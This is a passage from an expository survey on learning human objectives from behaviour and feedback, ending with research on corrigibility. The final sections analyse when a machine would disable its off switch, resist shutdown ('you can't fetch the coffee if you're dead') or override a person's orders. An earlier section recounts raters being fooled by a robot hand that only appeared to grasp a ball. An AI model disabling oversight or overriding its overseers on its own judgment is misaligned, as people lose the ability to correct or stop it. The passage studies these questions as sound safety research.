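(They describe 0.5 as nearly unrelated. By their formula, unrelated objectives are about 0.71 apart, and 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees. But 0.5 is also the distance between any real preference and complete indifference, so it is still a large error.)

The park example from the last section shows how this can happen. Under objective A, an hour in the park was worth 1 and an hour at home 0, and the discount factor was 0.5. Suppose the machine assumes 0.6. It might then infer an objective that gives 0 for staying at home, −11 for going to the park, 9 for staying there and 20 for leaving. At a discount factor of 0.6, this is objective A with a potential added, so it predicts the person's choices perfectly. At the true discount factor of 0.5, the added terms no longer cancel, and each hour in the park is worth 2 less than it should be. A machine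 that planned with this objective and the true discount factor would keep the person at home.

If the machine had assumed 0.501 instead, the same reversal would still be possible, but only with a potential 100 times larger and a reward of 2,000 for leaving the park. The theorem allows such objectives, but any sensible prior would give them very low probability. A machine that used the economists' anchor and fixed an hour at home at 0 would recover objective A with either discount factor. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible objectives might avoid some of their negative results, provided the restriction doesn't exclude the true one. They also point out that their definition is about the worst case, so a model could fail it and still work for most objectives.

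Errors about where actions lead work in much the same way. Suppose an action leads to either of two places with equal probability. The person's choices then depend only on the average reward, so rewards of 0 and 0 have the same effect as rewards of 100 and −100. If the true probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the averages are 0 and 2, and a machine whose model has equal probabilities could infer the wrong pair of rewards. Again, the smaller the error, the more extreme the rewards have to be to make the same difference.

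They also prove that no continuous model guarantees a small error in the inferred objective when the observed policy is slightly off. This is less serious for the person than it sounds. If β = 1 and only the next hour matters, someone who values the park 0.01 more than home picks it 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the observed frequency therefore reverses the inferred preference, but the person loses only 0.01 when the machine gets it wrong.

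These theorems don't contradict Hong and colleagues, who measure the distance between the numbers that describe two objectives. By that measure, preferences of 0.01 for the park and 0.01 for home are nearly the same. Skalse and Abate object that opposite objectives can be close under such a measure and equivalent ones far apart. They also doubt the assumption that one objective fits best, which most real problems violate, and say that Hong and colleagues never establish when log-concavity should hold. These criticisms are fair, but a measure that leaves out the size of a preference also leaves out how much the person would lose.

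The long treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024; journal version 2026), combines these results with those on identifiability and confirms that the inferred objective is sensitive to the assumed discounting and dynamics. The sensitivity to discounting matters because researchers often pick the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and estimates of how people discount vary widely. Most of the evidence also suggests that people discount hyperbolically, so no single discount factor describes them.

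### A known bias can be informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that irrationality can help as well as hinder the inference of objectives, if the machine accounts for it. They simulated each bias by changing one part of the standard equation for optimal planning. Some of the simulated people planned only a few steps ahead, and others were too optimistic, overestimated their control over events, or judged a whole experience by its best moment. The machine then inferred their objectives using the correct model of each bias.

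In one gridworld, a person crosses a slippery frozen lake with holes in it. The nearer of two rewards is worth either 0 or 1, and the farther one is worth 4. A rational person detours around a hole to reach the farther reward in either case, so a machine can't infer the nearer reward's value from the route. A person who plans just five steps ahead goes for the nearer reward only if it is worth 1, so a machine that knows how far ahead the person plans can infer its value.

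Random mistakes can be informative for a similar reason. A perfectly rational person always picks the better of two options, whether it is better by 1 or by 5. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational person picks it 73% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second, so the frequency also shows how strong the preference is. Chan and colleagues measure this with the *mutual information* between the objective θ and the policy d(θ) that it leads to:

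$$I(\theta; d(\theta)) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid d(\theta))$$

where H is again entropy. They prove that there are problems in which a rational person's policy carries no information about the objective and a Boltzmann-rational person's policy identifies it completely.

Twenty randomly generated worlds gave similar results. With enough data, every bias Chan and colleagues tried, except a distorted sense of gains and losses, led to better inference than perfect rationality did at some setting. They also simulated drivers merging into traffic, with four possible objectives. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the machine learned almost nothing. From drivers who planned only three steps ahead, it learned about as much as if it had narrowed the four objectives down to two.

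The benefit disappears if the machine assumes the wrong model. If a machine sees the short-sighted person on the lake walk to the nearer reward and assumes that they are Boltzmann-rational, it will infer that the nearer reward is worth almost as much as the further one, although the person never considered the further one. In the random worlds, this kind of mistake did far more harm than the biases themselves, and the machine could end up worse off than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. For example, the prior probability that Alice cares was 0.5, and six days of observation with the wrong model reduced it to 0.02.

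Knowing the type of a person's bias but not its strength was often much better for the machine than assuming Boltzmann rationality. The machine could even confuse two kinds of short-sightedness, a fixed planning horizon and a low discount factor, and still do better. This seems to conflict with Skalse and Abate's theorem about the discount factor. The likely explanation is that Chan and colleagues' machine chose among a small set of moderate objectives (64 in the random worlds), which excluded extreme ones like the reward of 2,000 for leaving the park.

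All the people in these experiments were simulated, and Chan and colleagues explain why this is hard to avoid. To measure the error, an experimenter has to know what a person really wants, and would normally learn this from the person's behaviour or answers. Both methods rely on a theory of the person's biases, but that theory is what is in question. Chan and colleagues also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. This might work for a merging manoeuvre, but it would need tests with real people, and the robot would have to know exactly what they had learned to do.

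### People who misunderstand the world

People can also mislead the machine by choosing well according to false beliefs. Suppose a person wrongly thinks that a robot will slip on ice, and so always directs it around a frozen patch. A machine that assumes the person knows how the robot moves will infer that they dislike ice, and will keep avoiding it even after someone explains that the robot has spikes.

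Researchers had long assumed that people's beliefs about the world influence the feedback they give on tasks with several steps. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested this in a randomised trial with 211 participants. Participants learned how movement worked in a gridworld, then read instructions that changed their understanding of it. A causal analysis showed that their beliefs influenced their feedback when they compared two routes, corrected a route or decided whether to press an off switch. The effect didn't depend on how the gridworld looked on the screen.

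So it is hard to avoid the problem by switching to another kind of feedback. If the same false belief influences all three kinds, a machine that multiplies their likelihoods as if they were independent will become more confident of the wrong objective. The trial is good evidence that false beliefs affect feedback, but it doesn't show how large the resulting error in an inferred objective would usually be. In everyday tasks, people may know the world well enough for the error to be small. But they often give feedback on unfamiliar machines, whose workings they are less likely to understand.

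### Asking more questions about a biased subject

If people are biased only about certain subjects, the machine might overcome the bias by asking more questions. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, tries to calculate how many it would need. Suppose a fraction α of all situations is "hard", meaning that people's answers there are biased by an amount ε. There are two possible worlds, which differ only in which option is better in the hard situations. If G is the value at stake, Gaikwad proves that after n questions the machine's expected loss in at least one of the two worlds is

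$$\text{loss} \;\ge\; \frac{G}{4}\, e^{-n\,\alpha\,\kappa(\varepsilon)}, \qquad \kappa(\varepsilon) = 4\varepsilon\,\text{artanh}(2\varepsilon)$$

With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this lower limit halves about every 170 questions. If only 1% of situations are hard, halving it takes about 850 questions, because most of them miss the hard situations. Gaikwad also argues that a machine that can recognise the hard situations needs only about log(G/η)/(2αε²) questions to reduce the loss to η.

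The lower limit is correct, but the real situation is worse because the loss never shrinks, however many questions people answer. In one world, option X is better and people pick the better option 60% of the time. In the other, Y is better and people pick the worse option 60% of the time. People pick X 60% of the time in both worlds, so their answers can't tell the worlds apart. The second result fails for the same reason, because a machine that knows where people are biased still has to know in which direction. Both results would make sense if people picked the better option 60% of the time in both worlds, but they would then describe people who are noisy rather than biased.

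This is the sign flip from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, confined to a few subjects. It is more plausible in this form because people who are sensible about most things can be reliably wrong about a few. Their answers on other subjects don't show which way they err on those few.

### Will better models of people be enough?

The optimists have the stronger argument about typical cases. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues and by Chan and colleagues, more accurate models usually led to more accurate objectives, and a rough model of the right bias worked better than the standard assumption. Shah argues in an introduction to Steinhardt's post that a hand-written model of human biases will be incomplete, but that it should do better than assuming people are optimal, and researchers can improve it as they notice its failures.

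The pessimists have the stronger case about guarantees. Skalse and Abate think it may be prohibitively difficult to guarantee accurate inferences about real people, and they recommend examining learned objectives carefully and combining behaviour with other kinds of data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that worst-case safety guarantees for acting on learned objectives are impossible in many reasonable settings. Assuming the wrong choice set can also make a person seem to want the opposite of what they want, and a better theory of biases wouldn't remove this error.

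Much of the disagreement arises from differences in which objectives the machine considers possible. The reassuring experiments limited it to one unknown number or a short list, while the alarming theorems allow objectives that no human has ever had. Real applications fall in between. An objective for a self-driving car might be a weighted sum of a few sensible features, but one for a general assistant would have to cover almost anything a person can care about. As the range of possible objectives widens, the machine gets closer to the conditions of the theorems and depends more on a good prior.

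Shah's plan also relies on someone noticing the failures. That is realistic when a mistake shows up as a bad prediction or an annoyed user, but much less so in the example of the 99 days of boring work, where the wrong model predicts better than the right one until the person's circumstances change. To find out whether a new model of people is an improvement, developers would therefore have to test it in situations unlike those it learned from, on people whose objectives they know independently, for example because they assigned them. The Lunar Lander experiment came close to such a test, but it had only ten pilots, and the machine never had to predict what they would do in a different game.

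## Can the machine learn how a person decides instead of assuming it?

A machine can treat the person's way of deciding as a second unknown and infer it together with the objective. If p is the planner, the process that turns an objective R into behaviour, Bayes' rule becomes

$$P(R, p \mid \text{choice}) \propto P(\text{choice} \mid R, p)\, P(R)\, P(p)$$

Summing over the planners then gives the probability of each objective. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't determine both R and p, so the machine also needs information about how people decide, which can come from the prior P(p) or from somewhere else. The methods differ mainly in where they get this information.

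### A walker who may know only one path

Suppose the machine thinks there is an even chance that the walker has never heard of the dry path. A walker who knows only the muddy path takes it whatever they want. With β = 1 and even odds on the two objectives, a muddy walk gives:

| Objective | Paths the walker knows | Chance of a muddy walk | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Save time" | Both | 0.88 | 0.28 |
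| "Save time" | Only the muddy one | 1 | 0.32 |
| "Clean shoes" | Both | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| "Clean shoes" | Only the muddy one | 1 | 0.32 |

The probability of "save time" is now 0.60, compared with 0.77 when the machine assumed that the walker knew both paths. It is lower because the machine now allows that the walker may know only one path, which would explain the same walk equally well under either objective. The walk also raises the probability that the walker knows only one path, from 0.5 to 0.63.

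Watching for longer barely helps. If the walker's knowledge doesn't change, a second muddy walk raises the probability of "save time" to 0.62, while a machine that is sure the walker knows both paths would reach 0.91. Further muddy walks slowly bring the 0.62 back down towards 0.5, because a long unbroken run of them increasingly suggests that the walker knows no other way home.

### False beliefs and temptation

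*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a machine that infers five things about a person at once: how much they value each option, what they believe about the world, how noisily they choose, how strongly they discount the future, and whether they foresee their own changes of mind. In the paper's example, a person walks through a small town to lunch, and the shortest way to a vegetarian café passes a donut shop.

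Suppose a person values the café at 10 and a donut at 6, and the café is two steps beyond the donut shop. The person discounts hyperbolically, like Alice with her paper, but with k = 1 and the delay counted in steps. Three steps before the donut shop, the donut is worth 6/4 = 1.5 and the café 10/6 ≈ 1.7, so the person heads for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donut is worth 6 and the café only 10/3 ≈ 3.3, so the person goes in.

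A *naive* person doesn't see this coming. A *sophisticated* one does, and may take a longer route that avoids the donut shop. Evans and colleagues capture the difference in one term of the person's expected utility:

$$EU_{s,d}[a] = \frac{U(s,a)}{1 + kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[EU_{s',\,d+1}[a']\big]$$

Here U is the utility of action a in state s, d is the delay, k is the strength of discounting, and a′ is the action the person expects to take next. A naive person predicts a′ as if they will still measure delays from today, while a sophisticated person resets the delay to zero, which is how they will actually choose when the time comes.

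In one test by Evans and colleagues, the machine was given a record of three lunches. The person ate donuts twice and once reached the café by the long route. A machine that left out time-inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' machine put the probability that the person preferred the café at 0.59, since someone who preferred donuts would have had no reason to make the detour. Of 50 people shown the same three lunches, 54% also thought the person preferred the café. That is too close to half to show a majority view, but it suggests that many people don't infer preferences just by counting choices.

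Other participants explained single lunches. One group of 120 people had already seen the person go to the café twice and knew that the person had accurate information. They rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it as the best explanation. Another 71 people, who had no such background, wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, as the model predicted. For example, the person on the long route might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. Temptation is a less likely explanation without background information because it requires a coincidence, in which the person likes the café more than the donut, but not by enough to resist the donut.

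The result depends on the list of possible biases. The machine could recognise temptation because Evans and colleagues had already built a model of temptation into it, and it would misread a person who went into the donut shop to meet a friend. Evans and colleagues also compare the machine's inferences with those of human observers, who may be wrong about what someone wants. They name finding a better standard as a priority.

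### Learning the planner from examples

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid using such a list. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. The machine can adjust the network until it reproduces the person's behaviour if the rewards are known, or adjust the rewards instead if the network is fixed.

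Their basic assumption is that the person plans in the same way in similar environments. This still allows the sign flip, so they added one of two further assumptions:

- The machine knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. It learns the planner from those tasks and uses it to infer the rewards in the others.
- The person is close to optimal. The machine first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, and then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person.

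Shah and colleagues tested both versions on 12 kinds of simulated people in small gridworlds. Half of these people chose the best action according to a planner that was either optimal or biased, and the other half added Boltzmann noise to the same planners. The score is the share of the maximum reward that the machine could earn by acting on the objective it inferred. Averaging their results by group gives:

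| Machine's model of the planner | People without noise | People with noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learns from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, starts near optimal, then learns | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact calculation, assumes near-optimal | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average. But for people whose choices had no noise, it did no better than assuming they were optimal, even though five of the six kinds were biased. Most of the gain over that assumption came from handling noise. The best evidence that the machine had learned a bias comes from noisy hyperbolic discounters, for whom learning the planner from known rewards scored about 99%, compared with about 76% for assuming Boltzmann noise.

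Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning how a person decides is much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planning calculation with a network. They are right about people who choose without noise, for whom the exact calculation did clearly better despite its wrong assumption. Across all 12 kinds of people, it did worse than either learned planner because it failed badly with most of the noisy ones. An exact calculation that assumed a suitable noise level might have beaten both, but their comparison doesn't include one.

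The assumption of near-optimality was essential. When Shah and colleagues left out the initial training on an optimal planner, the score fell to about 3%. Yet this version predicted people's actions in new mazes better than any other, with 72% accuracy for the optimal person compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal. It had learned a planner and rewards that together reproduced the behaviour, but the rewards were meaningless on their own.

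These experiments used 8,000 demonstrations for each kind of person, far more than anyone would give a household robot. People also probably use different shortcuts in different tasks, which would violate the basic assumption.

### Fitting the noise level

If much of the gain comes from judging the noise correctly, a simpler method may be enough. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues keep the Boltzmann formula and fit only β, separately for each kind of feedback. To do this, they give a person an objective and observe how well the person pursues it. Suppose someone told to keep their shoes clean takes the dry path on 8 evenings out of 10. If the dry path is worth 1 more than the muddy one, the best-fitting β is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. The machine then uses this β to interpret choices when the objective is unknown.

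Overestimating β does much more harm than underestimating it. If a walker who wants clean shoes takes a wrong turn into the mud, the likelihood of their true objective is 0.27 at β = 1, 0.05 at β = 3 and 0.007 at β = 5. Ghosal and colleagues prove that after any mistake, this likelihood falls exponentially as β increases. If a person never makes mistakes, their true objective is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the machine assumes, so a low β only makes the machine less confident.

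Fitting β also helped with some simulated people whose errors weren't Boltzmann noise, such as those who cared too little about the future. It didn't help with optimists, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Their best-fitting β varied from one objective to another, so the value from the calibration tasks didn't carry over.

The right β also affects which questions the machine should ask. Jeon and colleagues had recommended starting with demonstrations. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are the most informative when people choose carefully, but that comparisons are better when people choose very noisily, even if β is the same for both. A noisy demonstrator picks from a huge set of options, most of which reveal little about the objective, while the machine can choose a comparison between two options that are both relevant to it.

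Seven people then tried the method in a gridworld where slippery controls made demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved what the machine learned from their demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which they answered almost perfectly. Fitting helped most when the machine could choose which kind of feedback to request. The study was very small, and its results depend on people making the same errors with an assigned objective as with their own. Someone told to keep their shoes clean may watch the ground more carefully than someone who merely prefers clean shoes.

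### Errors that repeat and people who learn

The ordinary Boltzmann model treats each error as independent of the others. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, instead assign probabilities to whole policies, so a person who makes an error once is likely to repeat it. Suppose the walker chose a route once, with the usual probabilities, and has kept to it since. Three muddy walks are then no better evidence than one, so the probability of "save time" stays at 0.77, whereas a machine that treated the walks as independent choices would reach 0.97. This approach has to assume that better policies are more common than worse ones, which means people can be consistently wrong but are usually not very wrong.

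Errors can also fade as people learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a film viewer who is still finding out which genres they like. If the viewer is a *no-regret learner*, their average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. A machine that recommends whatever such a viewer watched last will do almost as well as the viewer, but it can't learn how the viewer ranks the other genres. Someone who watches only thrillers may hate everything else or may like all genres equally, with no regret either way.

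The machine can learn more from a viewer who keeps making Boltzmann errors, as long as the viewer's estimates of the genres become accurate. If the viewer watches thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and westerns 10%, then with β = 1, thrillers are worth log(0.6/0.3) = 0.7 more than comedies, and comedies are worth log(0.3/0.1) = 1.1 more than westerns. The paper proves that the average error of this method shrinks over time if the viewer learns fast enough, but the guarantee is weak for genres the viewer rarely watches. The machine has to know β, and that the viewer still watches westerns because of noise rather than, say, a weekly film night with a friend.

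### What is a rater comparing?

Machines are often trained by asking people to compare short clips of their behaviour, and people's beliefs influence these answers too. The usual model assumes that people judge each clip by the sum of its rewards, called the *partial return*. Suppose a robot in a corridor is three steps to the left of a treasure. Reaching the treasure gives a reward of 10, and each step gives −1. In clip A, the robot takes one step left, to a dead end. In clip B, it takes two steps right and stops one step short of the treasure. Clip A has the higher partial return (−1 rather than −2) because it is shorter, but most people would surely prefer B.

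Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, meaning how much worse its actions are than the best ones available. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, examine what happens when a machine uses the wrong one of these models. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose the *bootstrapped return*, which adds the person's own estimate V of what will happen after the clip:

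$$B(\xi) = R(\xi) + V(s_{\text{end}})$$

Here B(ξ) is the bootstrapped return of the clip ξ, R(ξ) is its partial return, and s<sub>end</sub> is the state in which it ends.

With β = 1, the models make these predictions:

| What the person compares | Clip A | Clip B | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | A, 73% |
| Regret (lower is better) | 2 | 0 | B, 88% |
| Bootstrapped return | 5 | 7 | B, 88% |
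| Bootstrapped return, if the person thinks the left end leads round to the treasure | 8 | 7 | A, 73% |

In the 2022 study, 50 people made 1,812 comparisons between clips of a delivery van. They had learned the rewards beforehand as amounts of money, so the experimenters knew the objective. The regret model predicted their answers better than the partial-return model, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62, and 0.69 for guessing. At these losses, the answer a person gave typically had a predicted probability of about 57%, 54% and 50% respectively, so even the regret model leaves most of the variation unexplained. The difference mattered more for the resulting policies. Knox and colleagues had to collect extra comparisons to help the partial-return model, which otherwise led to a policy worse than acting at random.

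### Mistaking value for reward

If people judge by regret and the machine assumes partial return, it learns something other than the reward. It learns the *optimal advantage* A*, the value of an action minus the value of the best action in the same situation:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

In the corridor, a step right has an advantage of 0 and a step left has an advantage of −2, because the robot has to take the extra step and then another to come back. Knox and colleagues prove that mistaking advantage for reward would be harmless if the machine learned the advantage perfectly. The best action always scores 0 and every other action scores less, so a machine that adds up these scores as rewards still takes the best actions.

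But when all clips are the same length, comparisons can't show whether every score is too high by the same amount. If the machine's scores are 1.5 too high, a step right earns 1.5 and a step left earns −0.5. Going right and then left earns 1, so the robot will keep moving back and forth forever instead of ending the task by taking the treasure. If the scores are too low, a machine may rush to finish a task that it should keep doing.

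Treating the advantage as a reward changed performance in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of those 75, the direction of the change could be correctly predicted from whether the machine could earn a positive total by going round in a loop. Knox and colleagues recommend including clips that continue past the end of the task, with zero reward for each further step. This pushes the best scores towards zero but doesn't always get them there.

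The same mistake may explain why training chatbots on human ratings works as well as it does. Developers usually treat each response as a separate task and ignore its effect on the rest of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the learned scores are rewards, but if they are advantages, picking the highest-scoring response is correct because the score already includes later effects. This requires raters who can judge what a response will lead to.

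### When the rater's beliefs are wrong

The regret model can go wrong when a person mistakenly thinks the left end of the corridor leads round to the treasure. They prefer clip A, and a machine that assumes they know the corridor will infer that something valuable is on the left. The bootstrapped model can attribute the preference to the person's V instead. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, with enough comparisons of clips of varying length, the machine recovers the right reward function up to a constant even if V is wrong. The constant doesn't matter here because their tasks never end.

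The theorem assumes that the person imagines the future the same way after every clip, and that where a clip ends doesn't matter in the very long run. In a simulation, two people had the same goal but different beliefs about whether a robot could leave one side of a grid and reappear on the other. The machine recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons for a grid of only 25 cells. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same place, because V then cancels out.

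Developers could also try to change the people instead of the model, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes. The machine's inferences then depend on raters comparing clips as intended, which developers can at least check on tasks with known rewards.

### What the rater thinks the machine did

All three models assume that the rater saw what happened. In a well-known case, raters watched a video of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but looked as if it was holding it, and the raters approved. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) suggest crediting the approval to the behaviour the rater *believed* they saw. The machine would then learn that people like the hand to grasp the ball, instead of learning that they like it to hover in front.

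Lang and Forré describe behaviour by features, such as "the hand holds the ball", and assume that the person gives each feature ω a value R(ω). If λ(ξ) lists how strongly each feature is present in the trajectory ξ, and ε(o) lists how strongly the rater thinks each is present in the observation o, then

$$\text{true value}(\xi) = \sum_{\omega} \lambda_\omega(\xi)\, R(\omega), \qquad \text{rating}(o) = \sum_{\omega} \varepsilon_\omega(o)\, R(\omega)$$

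If the machine knows λ and ε, it can solve the ratings for R. In one of their examples, a child rates four stories:

| What the child notices in the story | Rating |
|---|---|
| Rule-breaking, a moral | −3 |
| Events told out of order, a moral | 1 |
| Scary scenes, a moral | 0 |
| Events told very much out of order (strength 3), strong moral (strength 2) | 4 |

The second and fourth ratings can only both be right if telling events out of order is worth 2 and a moral is worth −1. That makes rule-breaking worth −2 and scary scenes worth 1, so four ratings are enough to predict the child's rating of any other story described by these features.

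The method fails if the rater never notices something important. Suppose a programmer rates several pieces of code and overlooks the security hole in one of them. The ratings then fit every possible value the programmer might place on security holes equally well, including a positive one, so a machine might learn to add more of them. One extra example in which the programmer notices a hole would show how the programmer values them, and the machine could then correct for the one the programmer missed.

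To do this, the machine has to know which holes the programmer noticed. This assumption is the hardest to meet in practice, because developers would need to know what raters overlook in work that the developers may not fully understand either. Lang and Forré's results are purely theoretical.

### Language models as a source of assumptions

Most of these methods need a list of possible objectives, biases or features, which language models might supply. GOOD, the 2025 method from the discussion of assistance games, already relies on a language model for a person's possible goals, and in Çağatan and Zhao's 2026 tests some models guessed what designers wanted without being told.

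Lang and Forré propose using large pretrained models to describe both what happened and what the rater believes happened. The description would only need to *cover* the person's own concepts, not match them exactly, meaning that it could represent every combination of values and ratings those concepts allow. They are encouraged by research that has found ways to translate a language model's internal activity into features that people can understand.

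A longer list can make the person's objective harder to infer, though. Lang and Forré prove that a covering description leaves at least as much ambiguity as the person's own. If a language model suggests a hundred reasons for a muddy walk, the machine is less likely to miss the real one, but it needs more evidence, or a good prior, to choose among them. A prior from a language model will also reflect how people usually explain one another's behaviour. If most writers mistake shyness for dislike, the machine may well do the same. AssistanceZero avoided some of this by training its simulated person on recordings of real players, but those recordings had to come from the same game.

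### Asking instead of watching

The machine can act to find out how a person decides. After one muddy walk, it gave "save time" a probability of 0.60 because the walker might not know about the dry path, so it could tell them about it. If the walker still takes the muddy path the next evening, the probability rises to 0.83, and if they switch to the dry one, it falls to 0.19. By the measure that Mindermann and colleagues use to choose questions, telling the walker and then watching should yield about 0.29 bits of information, compared with about 0.02 for just watching another walk.

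The machine could also ask which path the walker *would* take if they knew about both. Questions about hypothetical behaviour are especially useful when the real behaviour would be rare or dangerous. For example, a developer can show someone a simulated robot driving through lava and ask for a rating before any robot has done it. Lang and Forré's framework allows people to rate such simulations, which could cover cases that ordinary behaviour misses, such as the security hole that the programmer never noticed.

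If the walker answers hypothetical questions the way they would act, the machine learns the same 0.29 bits from asking the question as from telling them about the dry path. That assumption can fail even when people answer honestly. Asked a month ahead, people typically prefer $110 on day 31 to $100 on day 30, but when day 30 comes, some of them take the $100. A machine that relied on such a person's earlier answer would plan as if they were more patient than they are on day 30.

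## Does a machine that is unsure of the objective accept correction?

Asking people what they want only helps if the machine acts on the answer, including when the answer is "stop". AI safety researchers call a machine *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason not to let them. For example, a machine built only to fetch coffee does better if nobody can switch it off because, as Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the objective removes that reason.

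### The off-switch game

The game is a very small assistance game, so the machine's reward is whatever the outcome is worth to the person. The machine is considering one action. The person knows its value, U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over U. It has three moves:

- act at once, for example by disabling the off switch first, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
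- propose the action and wait, after which the person either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

A rational person lets the machine go ahead only if U is at least 0. Waiting therefore yields U when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, and no other move can do better in either case:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

Waiting is strictly better if the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad, however confident it is that the action is good.

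Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. Waiting for a person who never makes mistakes yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the person stops the action whenever it would be harmful.

This works only because the person's decision depends on U. If lightning struck the switch half the time, waiting would yield 1, and the machine would do better to disable the switch.

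### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. Waiting yields

$$0.6 \times 10 \times (1 - e) \;-\; 0.4 \times 10 \times e \;=\; 6 - 10e$$

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. More generally, if the machine thinks the action is good with probability p of at least 0.5, acting yields 20p − 10 and waiting yields 10p − 10e, so the machine waits only if e is below 1 − p, the probability that it would be wrong to act. So when a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the machine defers only to someone it expects to be wrong less often than itself. If it is 99% sure, it defers only to a person it thinks errs less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine that is certain defers only to a perfectly rational person.

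The e in this calculation is the machine's estimate, which may be wrong. Suppose the person actually errs 5% of the time, so waiting would yield 5.5. If the machine estimates the rate at 45%, it calculates that waiting would yield only 1.5, so it acts at once and gives up 3.5. A wrong model of the person can easily produce such an estimate. For example, the machine that watched Alice put off her paper could conclude that she acts largely at random, and would then have little reason to leave any decision to her.

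Sometimes a machine should not defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

A fixed error rate is crude, since people tend to be more careful when more is at stake. The paper therefore also uses the Boltzmann model. Let π(U) be the probability that the person lets the machine go ahead with an action of value U, and π′(U) the slope of that curve. If the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two moves is

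$$\sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] \;-\; |\mu|\, P(\text{the person overrules the machine})$$

The second term is what the machine would lose if the person overruled it at random, as the lightning does. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with how strongly the person's decision depends on U. If the person decides at random, the slope is zero, so only the loss remains. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) call both the normal distribution and the Boltzmann formula unrealistic here, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*.

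A machine becomes less useful if designers give it more uncertainty than the evidence supports in order to make it more deferential. It gets worse at picking which action to propose, and the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

### The price of obedience

In the off-switch game, the person can only approve or refuse. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who gives a series of orders, each of which the machine may follow or replace with an action it thinks the person would prefer. The paper proves that a machine with a correct model, acting on its average estimate of the objective, does at least as well as one that always obeys. The two do equally well only if the person is perfectly rational. As the machine learns, it disobeys more, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. A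 less rational person eventually gains more from this, but the gain takes longer because their orders are noisier evidence.

The result depends on the machine's model including the features the person might care about. Suppose the machine can choose routes of one, two or three kilometres, and the person orders the two-kilometre route because it is shady. If the model includes distance but not shade, it can't explain this order, because someone who dislikes walking would want the shortest route and someone who enjoys it would want the longest. The machine therefore treats the order as a mistake and overrides it.

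In simulations, machines whose list of features was incomplete obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than if they had followed every order. Machines whose list included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the right list, but still did better than they would have by always obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that including too many features is much safer than including too few.

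They also suggest a way for the machine to detect a missing feature. It obeys the first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it checks whether the objective that best explains that order alone would have led it to make the same choice. If the choices often differ, as they would with the shady route, the machine probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check helped machines with missing features and did not make the others perform worse in the long run. The check requires a machine that plans with the single best-fitting objective, which presumes a first order is correct. Having the wrong β does not change how such a machine acts.

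### When the fault is in the machine

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, looks at programming errors. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which and can tell the machine what to do. But there is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error that makes the risky action appear to be worth either 2 or 54.

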